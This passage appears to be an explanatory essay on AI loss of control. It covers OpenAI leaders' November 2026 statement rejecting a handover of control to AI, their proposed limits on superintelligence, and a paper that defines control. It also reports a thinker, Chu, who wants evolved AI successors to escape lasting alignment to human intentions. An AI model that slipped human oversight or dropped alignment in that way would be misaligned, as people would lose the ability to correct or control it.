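On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, rejected any handover of control to AI. If building superintelligence meant that people lost control of their future, they wrote, they would prefer not to build it at all. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states their core belief that AI should maximise human empowerment. Earlier that month, Altman had called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" and said that people in Silicon Valley were increasingly considering or advocating it, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

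Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The statement does not set an initial limit or name anyone to enforce it. If the limits worked, they would rule out Cosmic Beings that were separate from humanity and vastly more intelligent. They would leave room for Chu's other idea, that people could enhance themselves, because this would narrow the gap between people and AI.

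*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that one group can be in control while another has lost it. By this definition, giving up control would mean more than losing the ability to switch a machine off. If a small elite committed everyone to creating a Cosmic Being, most of humanity could lose control of its future before any such being existed.

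Chu's position also has implications for AI alignment, though these are inferences and he is not known to have stated them. A being with a will to keep evolving could not stay bound to human intentions forever, so permanent alignment would defeat his purpose. He would still need alignment at the start, to get people through the transition safely and to give the successors a reason to care about creativity rather than an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. His preferred method would make this early alignment difficult, because selection favours whatever survives and spreads, whether or not its makers intended it, and in the book he wants new forms of intelligence to "emerge through evolution, as nature does", only faster.
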